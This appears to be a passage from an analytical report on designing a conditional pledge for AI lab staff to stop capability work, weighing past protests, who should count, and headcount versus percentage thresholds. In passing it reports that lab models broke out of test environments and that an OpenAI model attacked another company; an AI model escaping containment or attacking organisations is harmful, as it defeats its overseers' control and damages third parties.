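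The public response was very large, but the effect on the companies was small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building, as paddo (2026) describes in *I Agree With Jacob*. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the posts by promising a bill to pause AI development, but he had already announced one earlier that month, according to Newton. A Senate inquiry opened the same week, but it concerned an OpenAI model's attack on another company.

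Coxon alone was enough to alarm the public, but many others had tried before, and anyone who treats this case as typical will badly overestimate what a resignation does. paddo calculates that Coxon's announcement had 28 times as many views as that of Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024. In February 2026 another Anthropic safety researcher left in distress at the pace of progress, and Newton remembers only "a minor stir".

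Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference mostly to timing. By September the public had read about AI models breaking into real companies and solving famous problems in mathematics, and was more ready to worry. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the posts to spread as far as they did.

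Coxon attracted the attention, but he was more believable because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke up at once. Hubinger's reply backing him drew another 41 million views, though Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years to much less notice. Without them, the company could more easily have treated Coxon as a disgruntled employee who had barely started. The July cross-lab letter had also given the public reason to think that he was not the only one worried.

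### Nobody has yet stopped the work

None of these cases shows staff halting the development of an AI system by stopping work on it. The dozen who left over Maven did not end the project by leaving. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori tried a sort of one-person strike. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, but the agreement went ahead.

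Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic paused some testing in the summer of 2026 after the companies' models broke out of test environments. The closest that staff have come to stopping development was in 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. If more than nine in ten of them had left, the company could hardly have gone on developing models, and the board knew it. That share is an upper limit on what is needed to stop development, and the true figure could be far lower, particularly if the lab cannot replace the people who leave.

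There are some reasons to think it is lower. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that their managers worry a great deal about losing people, and that the technology changes so fast that replacements are out of date by the time they are trained. Liguori thinks the labs could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. But these are the views of people who want the staff to have leverage. AI systems also now do a growing share of the labs' own research, which may make a walkout easier for the labs to survive than it would have been in 2023.

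Past actions are therefore least useful for choosing a threshold when a pledge is meant to stop the work. The 2026 Google letter can't provide one because its signers did not say they would stop doing anything.

### What a drafter can take from these cases

Two successes at bargaining and one clear failure, all with different demands, don't establish a threshold. Each success shows that the number of participants was enough in the circumstances, but a smaller number might also have worked. The failure shows that the number was too small for that demand at the time, but the same number might be enough for an easier one.

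These cases are also the famous ones. Newspapers rarely cover a petition with 40 names that a manager ignores, so small actions probably fail more often than this list suggests. Some quiet successes are missing too. In February 2026 Google reportedly dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, without any public protest.

None of the actions was a pledge conditional on how many others joined. The OpenAI letter came closest, but it was conditional on what the board did. The staff had not agreed to leave once a certain number had signed, and nobody had promised to stay if too few did. Employees who signed a letter acted immediately, usually knowing roughly how many others had signed. People who joined a pledge with hidden names would have to trust a number they could not see, and might have to give up their salary months later.

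That difference in sacrifice matters more than the difference in form. Thousands of people at these companies have signed something, and several hundred have threatened to resign with another job waiting, but no more than about a dozen in any one of these cases gave up a job over the issue. A pledge with a threshold of 600, whose signers agree to stop capability work without pay, would need about fifty times as many people to make a real sacrifice as gave up their jobs over Maven. People might well do so if they knew that others would too, but these cases don't test that.

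The route also affects whether a threshold is useful. People who want to bargain or stop the work have good reason to wait for others, because a small group can achieve little by either, but someone who wants to alarm the public may do better not to wait. If Coxon had signed a secret pledge that needed 500 names and kept quiet until it filled, his warning might never have appeared. A pledge meant for publicity would need either a low threshold or a public tally that could make news before the pledge triggered.

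| Case | Acted | Could have acted | Main risk to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 (bargaining) | About 4,000 signed, about 12 resigned | About 85,000 | Managers' disapproval; for 12, their jobs | Google did not renew the contract; it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 (bargaining, by threatening to stop the work) | More than 700 | About 770 | Very little, with jobs open at Microsoft | Board reversed itself within days |
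| Google letter, April 2026 (bargaining) | More than 600, later about 1,000 | About 190,000 | Managers' disapproval | Google signed the Pentagon agreement |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 (alarming the public) | 1 resigned, 2 colleagues backed him publicly | Several thousand at Anthropic | His job and unvested shares | More than 100 million people reached; Anthropic kept building |

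## Should a pledge count all staff or only key researchers?

More than 700 people signed the 2023 OpenAI letter, and nobody knows how many of them were indispensable to the company. If only a few dozen were, a pledge could count just those people. The May 2026 proposal instead counts every employee.

### The case for a dozen researchers

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in November 2026 that a company would negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threatened to leave. The argument relies on such researchers being scarce. Many people can write good software, but few have run the training of a very large model, and every lab would like to hire those who work for its rivals.

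Pay gives some idea of how few researchers are key. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the journalist Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, mentions billion-dollar packages. A company that pays somebody $200 million presumably expects to lose more than that without them. But some of the money may be only to keep them from joining a rival, and that part is weak evidence of how much work would stop if they went on leave.

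These researchers already seem to influence company policy. According to Curi, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes the shift to what it has seen in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also adjusting to a political backlash, so the researchers may be overstating their influence. On 1 October the company dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi takes as a sign that it will tolerate only so much dissent.

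A donation and two state bills are small concessions compared with giving up three months of capability work. Lovely thinks AI staff have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to turn those employers away from the main goal of automating human work. Even if Alexander is right that the company would negotiate, the researchers might get much less than a pause.

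OpenAI has already lost a group of about this size. Seven of its former staff, including its former vice president of research, Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years later. But the seven didn't offer to stay in return for anything, so their departure is evidence about how well a lab recovers from losing senior people, not about what it would concede to keep them.

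Each signature is also more likely to be decisive in a small pool. Suppose that half the pool has to sign and each person has a 50% chance of signing. The chance that a given person's signature decides the outcome is 18% in a pool of 20 and 2.5% in a pool of 1,000. If signing itself does her no harm, then in the small pool the payoff formula requires her benefit from a trigger to be at least about 4 times her loss from taking part. In the large pool, it has to be at least about 21 times her loss.

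### The case for everyone

When twelve very rich people stop work, a chief executive can tell the other staff that a clique is holding the company hostage. That is harder to say about 600 people out of 1,000. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* assumes that a company is less likely to put profit before safety if a wider group than its executives makes the decisions. Someone replied that workers may not care about safety as much as management does. If the reply is right, a broad pledge will probably miss its threshold, but one that met it would still show what most of the staff wanted.

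Employees are also safer in large numbers. Google dismissed 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against its contract with the Israeli government, Lovely recalls, but it could hardly have dismissed the 4,000 who signed the Maven letter. A dozen researchers might be safer than 50 ordinary engineers if they were irreplaceable, but they would find out whether they were only after making the threat.

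Signatories are harder to hide in a small pool. If a public tally shows 14 signatures from a pool of 20, a manager who knows the 20 names can treat each as 70% likely to have signed. With 150 signatures from a pool of 1,000, the figure is 15%. A narrow pledge may therefore carry a high risk of exposure even if nobody leaks the list.

A lab could also buy off a small group more easily than a large one. If a pledge needs 12 signatures and has exactly 12, the lab needs to persuade only one person, and a $20 million retention bonus is cheap compared with losing the other eleven for three months. If a pledge needs 150 signatures and has 160, the lab needs to persuade 11 people without knowing who the 160 are. But a lab could buy off a large group too. Lovely cites a *New York Times* report that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised the pay and stock awards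 of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

If a pledge counts only key researchers, someone has to decide who is key, and people will disagree about the list. Those left off may resent being asked to support a pledge that does not count them. A list of the 40 people whose loss would hurt each lab most would also be very useful to recruiters at other labs.

The drawback of a broad pool is that most people in it care more about other things. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google staff (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). That spring's letter against classified military work eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* argues that workers often act on workplace safety but much less often on problems, such as pollution, that don't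 directly affect their work. A drafter could attract more signers by adding a demand for job security, but the lab could then satisfy many of them without slowing down.

### Who would probably sign

Most of the lab staff who have publicly warned about AI risk under their own names, such as Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Jan Leike, have worked on safety. This is unsurprising, since people who worry about AI risk tend to choose jobs that reduce it, but it is a problem for a pledge that counts everybody equally.

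Suppose a made-up lab has 1,000 research staff, with 150 working on safety and 850 on capabilities. If 60% of the safety staff and 8% of the capabilities staff would sign, the pledge would get 90 signers from safety and 68 from capabilities. The total of 158 would meet a threshold of 150.

The effect depends on the pledged action. If signers promise to do no capability work, the 90 safety researchers have no such work to stop, so the lab loses 8% of its capability staff for three months and would probably cope. If signers promise to resign, the lab loses 60% of its safety staff and 8% of its capability staff, and the work that remains is more dangerous than before. The total number of signers is the same in both cases, so a drafter who looked only at that number would judge them equally successful.

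Some critics of the labs dispute that losing safety staff does harm. They argue that much safety work speeds up the release of stronger models by making models obedient enough to sell, and that respected people who stay at a lab lend it their approval even if they do nothing harmful themselves. On this view, safety researchers who leave en masse withdraw that approval and show recruits, journalists and governments that the people who know the safety plans best do not trust them.

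Past cases give this argument mixed support. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon drew tens of millions of views, partly because he still led a safety team. But OpenAI carried on after Leike left in 2024, and so did Anthropic after Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter that drew millions of views. Ninety departures on one day would be a much bigger story than either, but they would happen only once, and the lab could then hire replacements who worry less. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* expects hiring teams to start filtering out safety-minded applicants if safety-minded employees become known for wanting to slow the company down.

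Not everyone who leaves comes from a safety team. Coxon, for example, worked on making models more capable. The Chinese commentary *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarizes interviews that *New York Magazine* published on 5 October with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. People with such different reasons might sign the same pledge but would disagree about what should end it.

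The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* include people well outside the safety teams, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, but signing required only their names. Nobody has published the figure a drafter most needs, which is how many capability researchers would sign a pledge that required a sacrifice.

A drafter who can't find out how many signers work on capabilities could write a minimum into the condition. The pledge might require 150 signers at a lab, at least 100 of whom work on capabilities. In the example above, only 68 of the lab's signers do, so the pledge would not trigger and the 90 safety researchers would keep their jobs. They could still sign, and their signatures would help reassure nervous colleagues.

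### Shares that have not vested

Lab employees receive much of their pay as shares that vest only after they have stayed for a set time. The people a lab most needs to keep generally have the most unvested shares. These shares reflect a researcher's leverage, but they also give the researcher a reason not to use it. A pledge limited to key researchers would include only people in this position.

The size of the deterrent depends on the action. Suppose a researcher has $100 million of shares vesting evenly over four years. Three months of unpaid leave that pauses vesting would cost her about $6 million, or only delay that amount if the lab extends the schedule. If the lab dismisses her in the first month, she loses nearly all the shares. An assistant at the same lab with $200,000 of unvested shares risks 1/500 as much, although that may well be most of what the assistant owns.

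Money already earned, by contrast, makes leaving easier. Somebody who has vested $50 million can live without a salary, and Curi mentions that elite researchers often get favorable vesting schedules. Coxon, for example, still had his OpenAI shares when he resigned. Researchers who have been at a lab for several years may therefore be better able to take the risk than equally talented recent hires.

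Vested shares are another problem because a successful pause would probably reduce their value. That loss would lower the benefit B in the payoff formula for every shareholder in the lab, but it gives no one a reason to leave the pausing to others, since shareholders would bear it whether or not they signed. 不懂经 adds that a company may let departing staff keep vested shares only if they sign an agreement not to disparage it. A researcher would want to read her contract before signing a pledge that included speaking publicly.

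Visas, like shares, can keep people from signing. Many AI researchers in the United States are on visas tied to their jobs, and a dismissal could force them to leave the country. A visa holder with no shares may be less able to sign than a millionaire citizen. Broadening the pool therefore brings in people who have less money to lose but aren't necessarily freer to sign.

### What AI agents change

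A walkout of a given size achieves less if a lab needs fewer people to keep its research going. Figures from Anthropic suggest that this is starting to happen. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work.

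Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 research staff stop work, they are average in every way, and the others do not cover for them. If AI leads 26% of the work and carries on without them, the lab loses 30% of the remaining 74%, or about 22% of its research. If the AI-led work needs supervision and falls in proportion, the lab loses the full 30%. These losses are fairly close today. If AI led 80% of the work, they would be 6% and 30%, and the effect of the same walkout would depend almost entirely on whether the AI-led work needed supervision from the staff who had stopped.

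For now, labs still need human staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A lab could therefore lose most of the people who monitor training runs with little disruption, at least until something went wrong that the agents had not seen before.

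The people who direct agents may matter more than they used to. According to the same Anthropic filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, so each engineer who stops work now accounts for much more code. But the company owns the agents and can assign them to a colleague the next morning. She is harder to replace if much of her job is knowing which experiments to run, because the company can't reassign that knowledge as easily. If only a few dozen people at each lab have it, automation strengthens the case for a narrow pool. Automation also means the pledge has to specify what happens to a signer's agents, since a researcher could go on leave and let them continue her project.

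Delay hurts the signers whichever group the pledge counts. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) says that AI has already eroded much of the power that tech workers recently had. Lovely expects AI researchers to lose their leverage before everyone else does, because full automation of their work would let companies replace their most expensive employees with chips. DeepMind's organizers gave Steinhorn the same reason for unionizing now. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a pledge that took two years to fill might trigger at a threshold that no longer suited the labs.

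### Rules for who counts

Once the drafters decide what kind of person to count, they need a rule that different people would apply the same way, but all the obvious rules have problems.

| Rule | Who counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | Anyone with a research or engineering title | OpenAI and Anthropic call most of their technical staff "member of technical staff" |
| Team | Anyone on a team that trains models | Managers can rename teams or move people |
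| Published credits | Anyone named as an author of a model's technical report | Google's 2025 paper on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people |
| Access | Anyone who can start a large training run | Only the lab can check |
| Own description | Anyone who says that most of their work is on capabilities | Nobody can check |

Access is probably the best guide to who can slow a lab down, but outsiders can't use it. Organizers might ask signers to describe their work and have a few trusted colleagues confirm it. This would be more accurate than relying on job titles, but more people would know who had signed.

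The rule also needs a date, because people join, leave and change jobs, and a lab that knew about the pledge could change the pool on purpose. If the threshold is 150, 160 people have signed, and dismissed signers drop out of the count, the lab can prevent the trigger by dismissing 11 of them. If the pledge counts everyone who was employed on 1 June, even those dismissed since, the lab can't do that, but the pledge could trigger with fewer than 150 people left to stop work. A compromise is to keep counting people the lab dismissed and drop those who left by choice. Signers would then know that dismissing them could not stop the pledge, and the lab might be less eager to try.

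### The DeepMind unit

In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union announced a 98% vote to seek recognition at Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only the union's members at DeepMind had voted, not the whole staff. A company spokesperson could therefore say that there had been no vote to unionize. If organizers run a pledge only among people who already agree, they will get a similarly high percentage, and the company can reply in the same way.

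Google turned down voluntary recognition later that month and offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, Reuters reported. In November the unions went to the Central Arbitration Committee, which has a procedure for settling the pool. According to its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), the committee first decides whether an application can proceed. It then invites the employer and the union to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of workers the union would represent, and decides the matter itself if they cannot. The pool of eligible voters is therefore known before any vote.

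The unit of about 1,200 people is defined by workplace. Steinhorn describes it as DeepMind's London staff, and Computer Weekly notes that the company has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe. The unions are using British law, so the unit excludes a researcher in California who does the same job on the same model. This suits a union, which negotiates for the people in a particular workplace, but a pledge meant to halt Gemini would have to count the researchers in California too.

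A pledge also differs from a ballot because anyone who ignores the email in effect refuses, while people who don't vote neither help nor hurt the organizers. The DeepMind organizers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will vote, but the same turnout may not be enough for a pledge that uses their unit as its pool.

Pledge organizers could copy the use of a referee. They have no committee to appeal to, but they could ask someone the labs' staff trust, perhaps a retired judge or a professor with no ties to any lab, to decide who is on the list and settle doubtful cases before the count begins.

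### Managers and executives

Signatures from senior staff are good publicity for a pledge. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the Google letter in April 2026, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). A junior engineer may feel much safer signing after her manager has, but she may also feel that she has no choice. A manager who changes sides can also inform the lab about the pledge.

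The US National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. It excludes supervisors, who include people who use their own judgment to hire, fire, discipline or direct others. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. Leading a project does not by itself make somebody a supervisor, but many key researchers would be supervisors or managers, or close to it. A narrow pool could thus consist largely of people whom the lab could lawfully dismiss for signing.

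Protection for everyone else is also limited. A lab could argue that the speed of AI development is a business decision, not a working condition. Even in a lawful strike over pay, an American employer can hire permanent replacements.

Including executives in a pledge raises a further problem under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement. The leaders had not signed a pledge. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work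 need not wait for one.

A pledge that counts chief executives or chief scientists would give such plaintiffs much better written evidence. People with authority at rival companies would be promising to stop developing a product for a fixed number of months if the others promised the same. A court might decide that they had signed as individuals, but people who direct a company's research can't easily stop it in a private capacity.

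Ordinary employees may have an antitrust defence that executives lack. American law largely exempts workers from antitrust rules when they act together over their own labour, and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court made that exemption depend on a union acting in its own interest and not combining with non-labour groups. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers staff of rival companies who have no union and want to slow down a technology. If it does, adding executives to the pool could jeopardise the exemption for everyone else.

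The safest pledge would exclude anyone who can commit a company's budget or decide what it trains, and would keep the list of names from them. It would lose some of its most impressive signatures as a result. Executives could publish a separate statement of support, but the subscribers' suit is about such statements. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies and said they would welcome guidance from regulators instead.

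## Should the threshold be a headcount or a share?

Once drafters have decided whose signatures count, they can write the threshold as a number of people or as a percentage of the pool. At Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, 150 people and 3% of the staff are nearly the same threshold, but at Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% is about 5,700 people. Staff at rival labs signed two joint letters in 2026, and the signature counts give an idea of how differently the two kinds of threshold would work at the same companies.

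### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that they wanted the leaders of both companies to insist on the same limits as Anthropic. The signers thought the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quoted the letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

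By the first Thursday evening, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed. Axios put Alphabet's workforce at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000, so Google had about four times as many signers but a smaller share of its employees, about 0.08% compared with 0.4% at OpenAI. Two days later the count was 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns About Potential Military AI Use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a total of nearly 900 by 10 March.

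The organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified the signatures and let signers hide their names from the public. Press accounts differ on who could sign. Lee (2026) reported that the organizers also invited former staff, while *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees* describes all the signers as current employees. A few former employees would do little harm to a headcount meant to make news, but they would inflate a share because they would be counted among the signers and not among the staff.

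### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, drew more people from more labs. A copy of its list from 28 July, the day the letter came out, has 1,134 signers, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Mistral and Microsoft.

Signing was a small commitment, since the letter asked Washington to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the wording for much of the letter's support. The drafters wrote "pace" where earlier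 campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people who disagreed about the risk could sign.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter. For their staff, the cost of taking part (c) and the exposure cost (e) in the payoff formula were close to zero. Meta's staff may have been less comfortable. On the day their chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' talk was full of "doom".

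The share of signers who stayed anonymous roughly indicates how exposed people felt. In July, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) kept their names off the public list. About half of the February signers had done so when Engadget counted them, and they were opposing something their own employers were negotiating.

The July list gives an employer for every signer, including the anonymous ones. An outsider can therefore count signers by lab, but has to trust the organizers about the employers of nearly a quarter of them. The organizers knew more than they published. One OpenAI employee said they had signed under their real name and that the organizers had listed them as Roon, their online pseudonym.

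### Dividing by the right staff

On the evening of 28 July Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, searched the list for each company's name and divided by the number of employees LinkedIn showed. thezvi reprints the results:

- Anthropic: 546 of 5,567, or 9.8%
- OpenAI: 350 of 10,473, or 3.3%
- Google and DeepMind: 199 of 10,219, or 1.9%

These figures are approximate. A search for "Google" can find the same person twice, since one entry reads "Google DeepMind, Google". The Google signers also include people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, while the 10,219 appears to cover only DeepMind. DeepMind's own share was therefore probably below 1.9%.

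LinkedIn's figure for Anthropic was too high. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the registration filing that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, two months after Trask's count. The company had about 940 at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady rate between those dates, it had about 4,500 when the letter came out, and about 12% of them signed.

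Alphabet and Meta report only a company-wide headcount, so the size of their AI staff has to come from other sources. Meta had about 79,000 employees at the end of 2025. In October 2025 the press reported that its AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had just under 3,000 after a round of layoffs, a figure now more than a year old. The table counts the signers on the 28 July copy of the list.

| Signers | Compared with | Share |
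|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 533 | 5,300 employees (company filing, September) | 10% |
| OpenAI, 330 | 10,473 employees (LinkedIn, July) | 3.2% |
| Google, 191 | About 190,000 employees of Alphabet | 0.1% |
| Google, 191 | 10,219 employees of DeepMind (LinkedIn, July) | Up to 1.9% |
| Google, 191 | Just over 3,000 credited authors of the Gemini 2.5 report | Up to 6% |
| Meta, 62 | About 79,000 employees of Meta | 0.08% |
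| Meta, 62 | Just under 3,000 people in its AI group | Up to 2% |

Google's share could be 0.1% or 6%, depending on whom the drafter counts as its staff. For the February letter, that choice determines whether Google or OpenAI had the larger share of its staff sign. Google's 573 signers were 0.3% of Alphabet's staff, about a third of OpenAI's 0.9%. If they all worked at DeepMind, they were 5.6% of its staff, six times OpenAI's share.

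Google would have met a threshold of 150 people per lab in July, with 41 more signers than it needed. A 3% threshold would have required 307 people from DeepMind alone.

### What a headcount does well

Anyone can check a headcount by counting names, and if the names are secret, a referee can count them without knowing anything about the company. People also understand a headcount immediately. The press reported that 1,134 or 1,200 employees signed the July letter, and "4% of staff at three labs" would have been a much weaker headline.

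Losing 150 people affects a small lab more than a large one. If 150 people stopped work at each lab, Anthropic would lose 2.8% of its staff and OpenAI 1.4%. Anthropic's employees might reasonably object to terms under which their lab loses twice the share of staff that OpenAI does.

### What a share does well

A share is a better guide to how much work would stop, as long as it is a share of the people who do that work. If a lab doubles in size by hiring salespeople, researchers become half as large a share of its staff but are no easier to replace. The July signers included recruiters, account executives and a content producer. thezvi thinks the organizers focused on senior people and that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, so the percentage of all staff probably understates how much the signers mattered to their labs.

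A threshold set as a share is harder to apply because someone has to know the size of the pool. Anthropic's headcount is public because the company filed to go public. The two published figures for DeepMind's London staff are 1,000 and 1,200, so a 20% threshold could mean 200 people or 240. If 220 people signed, the organizers and the company could honestly disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

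Employers can also change the size of the pool. KQED cites a TechCrunch report that Google had let go of between 1,500 and 3,000 engineers in 2026. Laying off people who haven't signed raises the signers' share. Suppose 195 of a lab's 1,000 employees have signed a pledge with a 20% threshold. If the lab then lays off 25 non-signers, the 195 become 20% of the remaining 975, and the pledge triggers without any new signatures.

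Under a 20 percent threshold, a lab could prevent a trigger by enlarging the pool. If 199 of 1,000 people had signed, one more signature would be enough, but if the lab added 100 people, the pledge would need 21 more. Hiring 100 engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. A parent company like Alphabet could instead move 100 people into the unit from another department for almost nothing.

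### A lab that doubles in size

AI labs often grow quickly. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that in 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February to 770, and Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. A pledge written for Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024 with a threshold of 150 would have required 16% of the company to sign. By September 2026, 150 people were 2.8% of the company.

Suppose the drafters of a pledge want a fifth of a lab to sign. The lab has 1,000 employees when the pledge opens, so a fifth is 200 people. It hires steadily and has 2,000 employees a year later, with nobody leaving. Signatures also come in steadily, and by the end of the year 25% of the original staff and 10% of the new hires have signed. New hires may well be less willing to sign, since they have just chosen to join and often have no vested shares.

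| Threshold | What happens | Who stops work |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | Triggers in the seventh month | 200 of about 1,570 employees (13%) |
| 20% of current staff | Fails, with 350 signers at the end of the year and 400 needed | Nobody |
| 20% of the staff on the first day, counting only those people | Triggers in the tenth month | 280 of about 1,800 employees (16%), including 80 new hires |

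At this lab, the 20% target rises by nearly 17 people a month, but only about 8 of each month's new hires sign, so the rest of the increase has to come from the original staff.

Whether the early trigger is a success depends on why the drafters chose a fifth. If they thought 200 colleagues would be enough to protect one another from dismissal, the headcount worked, although 200 people may be easier to dismiss from a lab of 1,570 than from one of 1,000. If they thought the lab could not manage without a fifth of its staff, 200 people have given up their pay for a stoppage that is probably too small. Some signers will have a number as their personal minimum and others a proportion, so a staff survey would have to ask about both.

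### Fixing the denominator on a date

Drafters can avoid most of the arguments about the pool by measuring it once, for example on the day the pledge opens, and publishing the threshold as a headcount for each lab. On the figures above, 3% would become 159 people at Anthropic and 315 at OpenAI. Signers could then track progress towards a target that the employer could no longer change. An error in measuring the pool would matter little as long as everyone knew the target in advance. Using LinkedIn's figure for Anthropic would have added about eight people to the target.

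If new hires can sign but the denominator is fixed, the share of signers can eventually exceed 100%. More than 700 people signed the OpenAI letter in November 2023, which was about 187% of the company's staff that February. The rule in the last row of the table avoids this by counting only people who were on staff on the first day. But after a year of fast growth, half the lab may be new, and the pledge would not count any of them who were willing to stop.

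A short deadline limits how far a fixed headcount can fall as a share of a growing staff. At Anthropic's average growth rate since the end of 2024, its staff doubles about every eight and a half months. It grows by 28% in three months, so a headcount set at 20% of the staff would fall to just under 16% in that time, and to about 7% in a year. An organizer who needed longer than three months could close the pledge, measure the labs again and ask people to sign a new version. Some signers would be lost each time, but that seems better than keeping a target that nobody has checked since the lab was half the size.

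### The larger of N people or x%

The pledge could also set both a headcount and a share as minimums, such as 150 people or 3% of the staff, whichever is larger. The headcount would apply at labs with fewer than 5,000 employees and the share at bigger ones. Employees would then not have to stop work in a group of only 30 at a lab of 1,000, or only 150 at a lab of 10,000.

If the July signatures had been pledges, Anthropic would have met its threshold of 159 with 533 signers, and OpenAI would have met its threshold of 315 with 330. Google had 191 signers, fewer than the 307 needed for DeepMind, and Meta had 62 of the 150 it needed.

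This rule is always at least as hard to meet as a plain headcount or a plain share, and a small lab with 120 employees could not find 150 signers even if everyone agreed. The drafters could cap the requirement at half of a lab's staff, although each extra clause makes the pledge harder to explain to someone deciding whether to risk a job over it. The rule also doesn't account for growth, so it still needs a date for counting staff.

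### Removing people who leave

The 28 July list includes Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori at Google. All three had resigned by the end of October. Three departures hardly affect a total of more than 1,000, but people who are worried enough to sign a pledge may be more likely than their colleagues to quit.

Suppose 200 people at a lab of 1,000 have signed, and 30 of them (15%) leave over the next year. If the organizers keep counting the leavers, the pledge can trigger when only 170 of those 200 can still stop work. If the organizers remove the leavers, the pledge needs 30 new signers to get back to 200. A share rule has the same problem if the lab replaces the leavers with people who don't sign, because the signed share then falls from 20% to 17%.

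Removing signers who have left the lab, other than those it dismissed, is right in principle because counting them is a poor measure of what the lab would lose. But it is hard to find out who has left. The May 2026 proposal relied on signers to withdraw when they changed jobs, and some would forget. Organizers could ask everyone to confirm every three months and drop those who don't reply, but they would also drop people who were on holiday or had stopped checking a private email account. Each message would also give an employer another chance to discover a signer.

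Some departing employees will join another lab in the pledge, as Coxon did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. If the pledge counts each lab separately, the organizers should move the person's signature to the new employer's count. But if the pledge counts only people who were on staff when it opened, the signer would drop out of the first lab's count and be ineligible for the second's.

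## Does a pledge have to cover several rival labs at once?

An Anthropic researcher might refuse to stop work even if 2,000 colleagues would join her, because she expects OpenAI to use the time to get ahead. A threshold at her own lab can't remove that worry, whether it is a headcount or a share of staff. A coverage condition is meant to remove it by requiring participation at rival labs too.

### The argument from rivals

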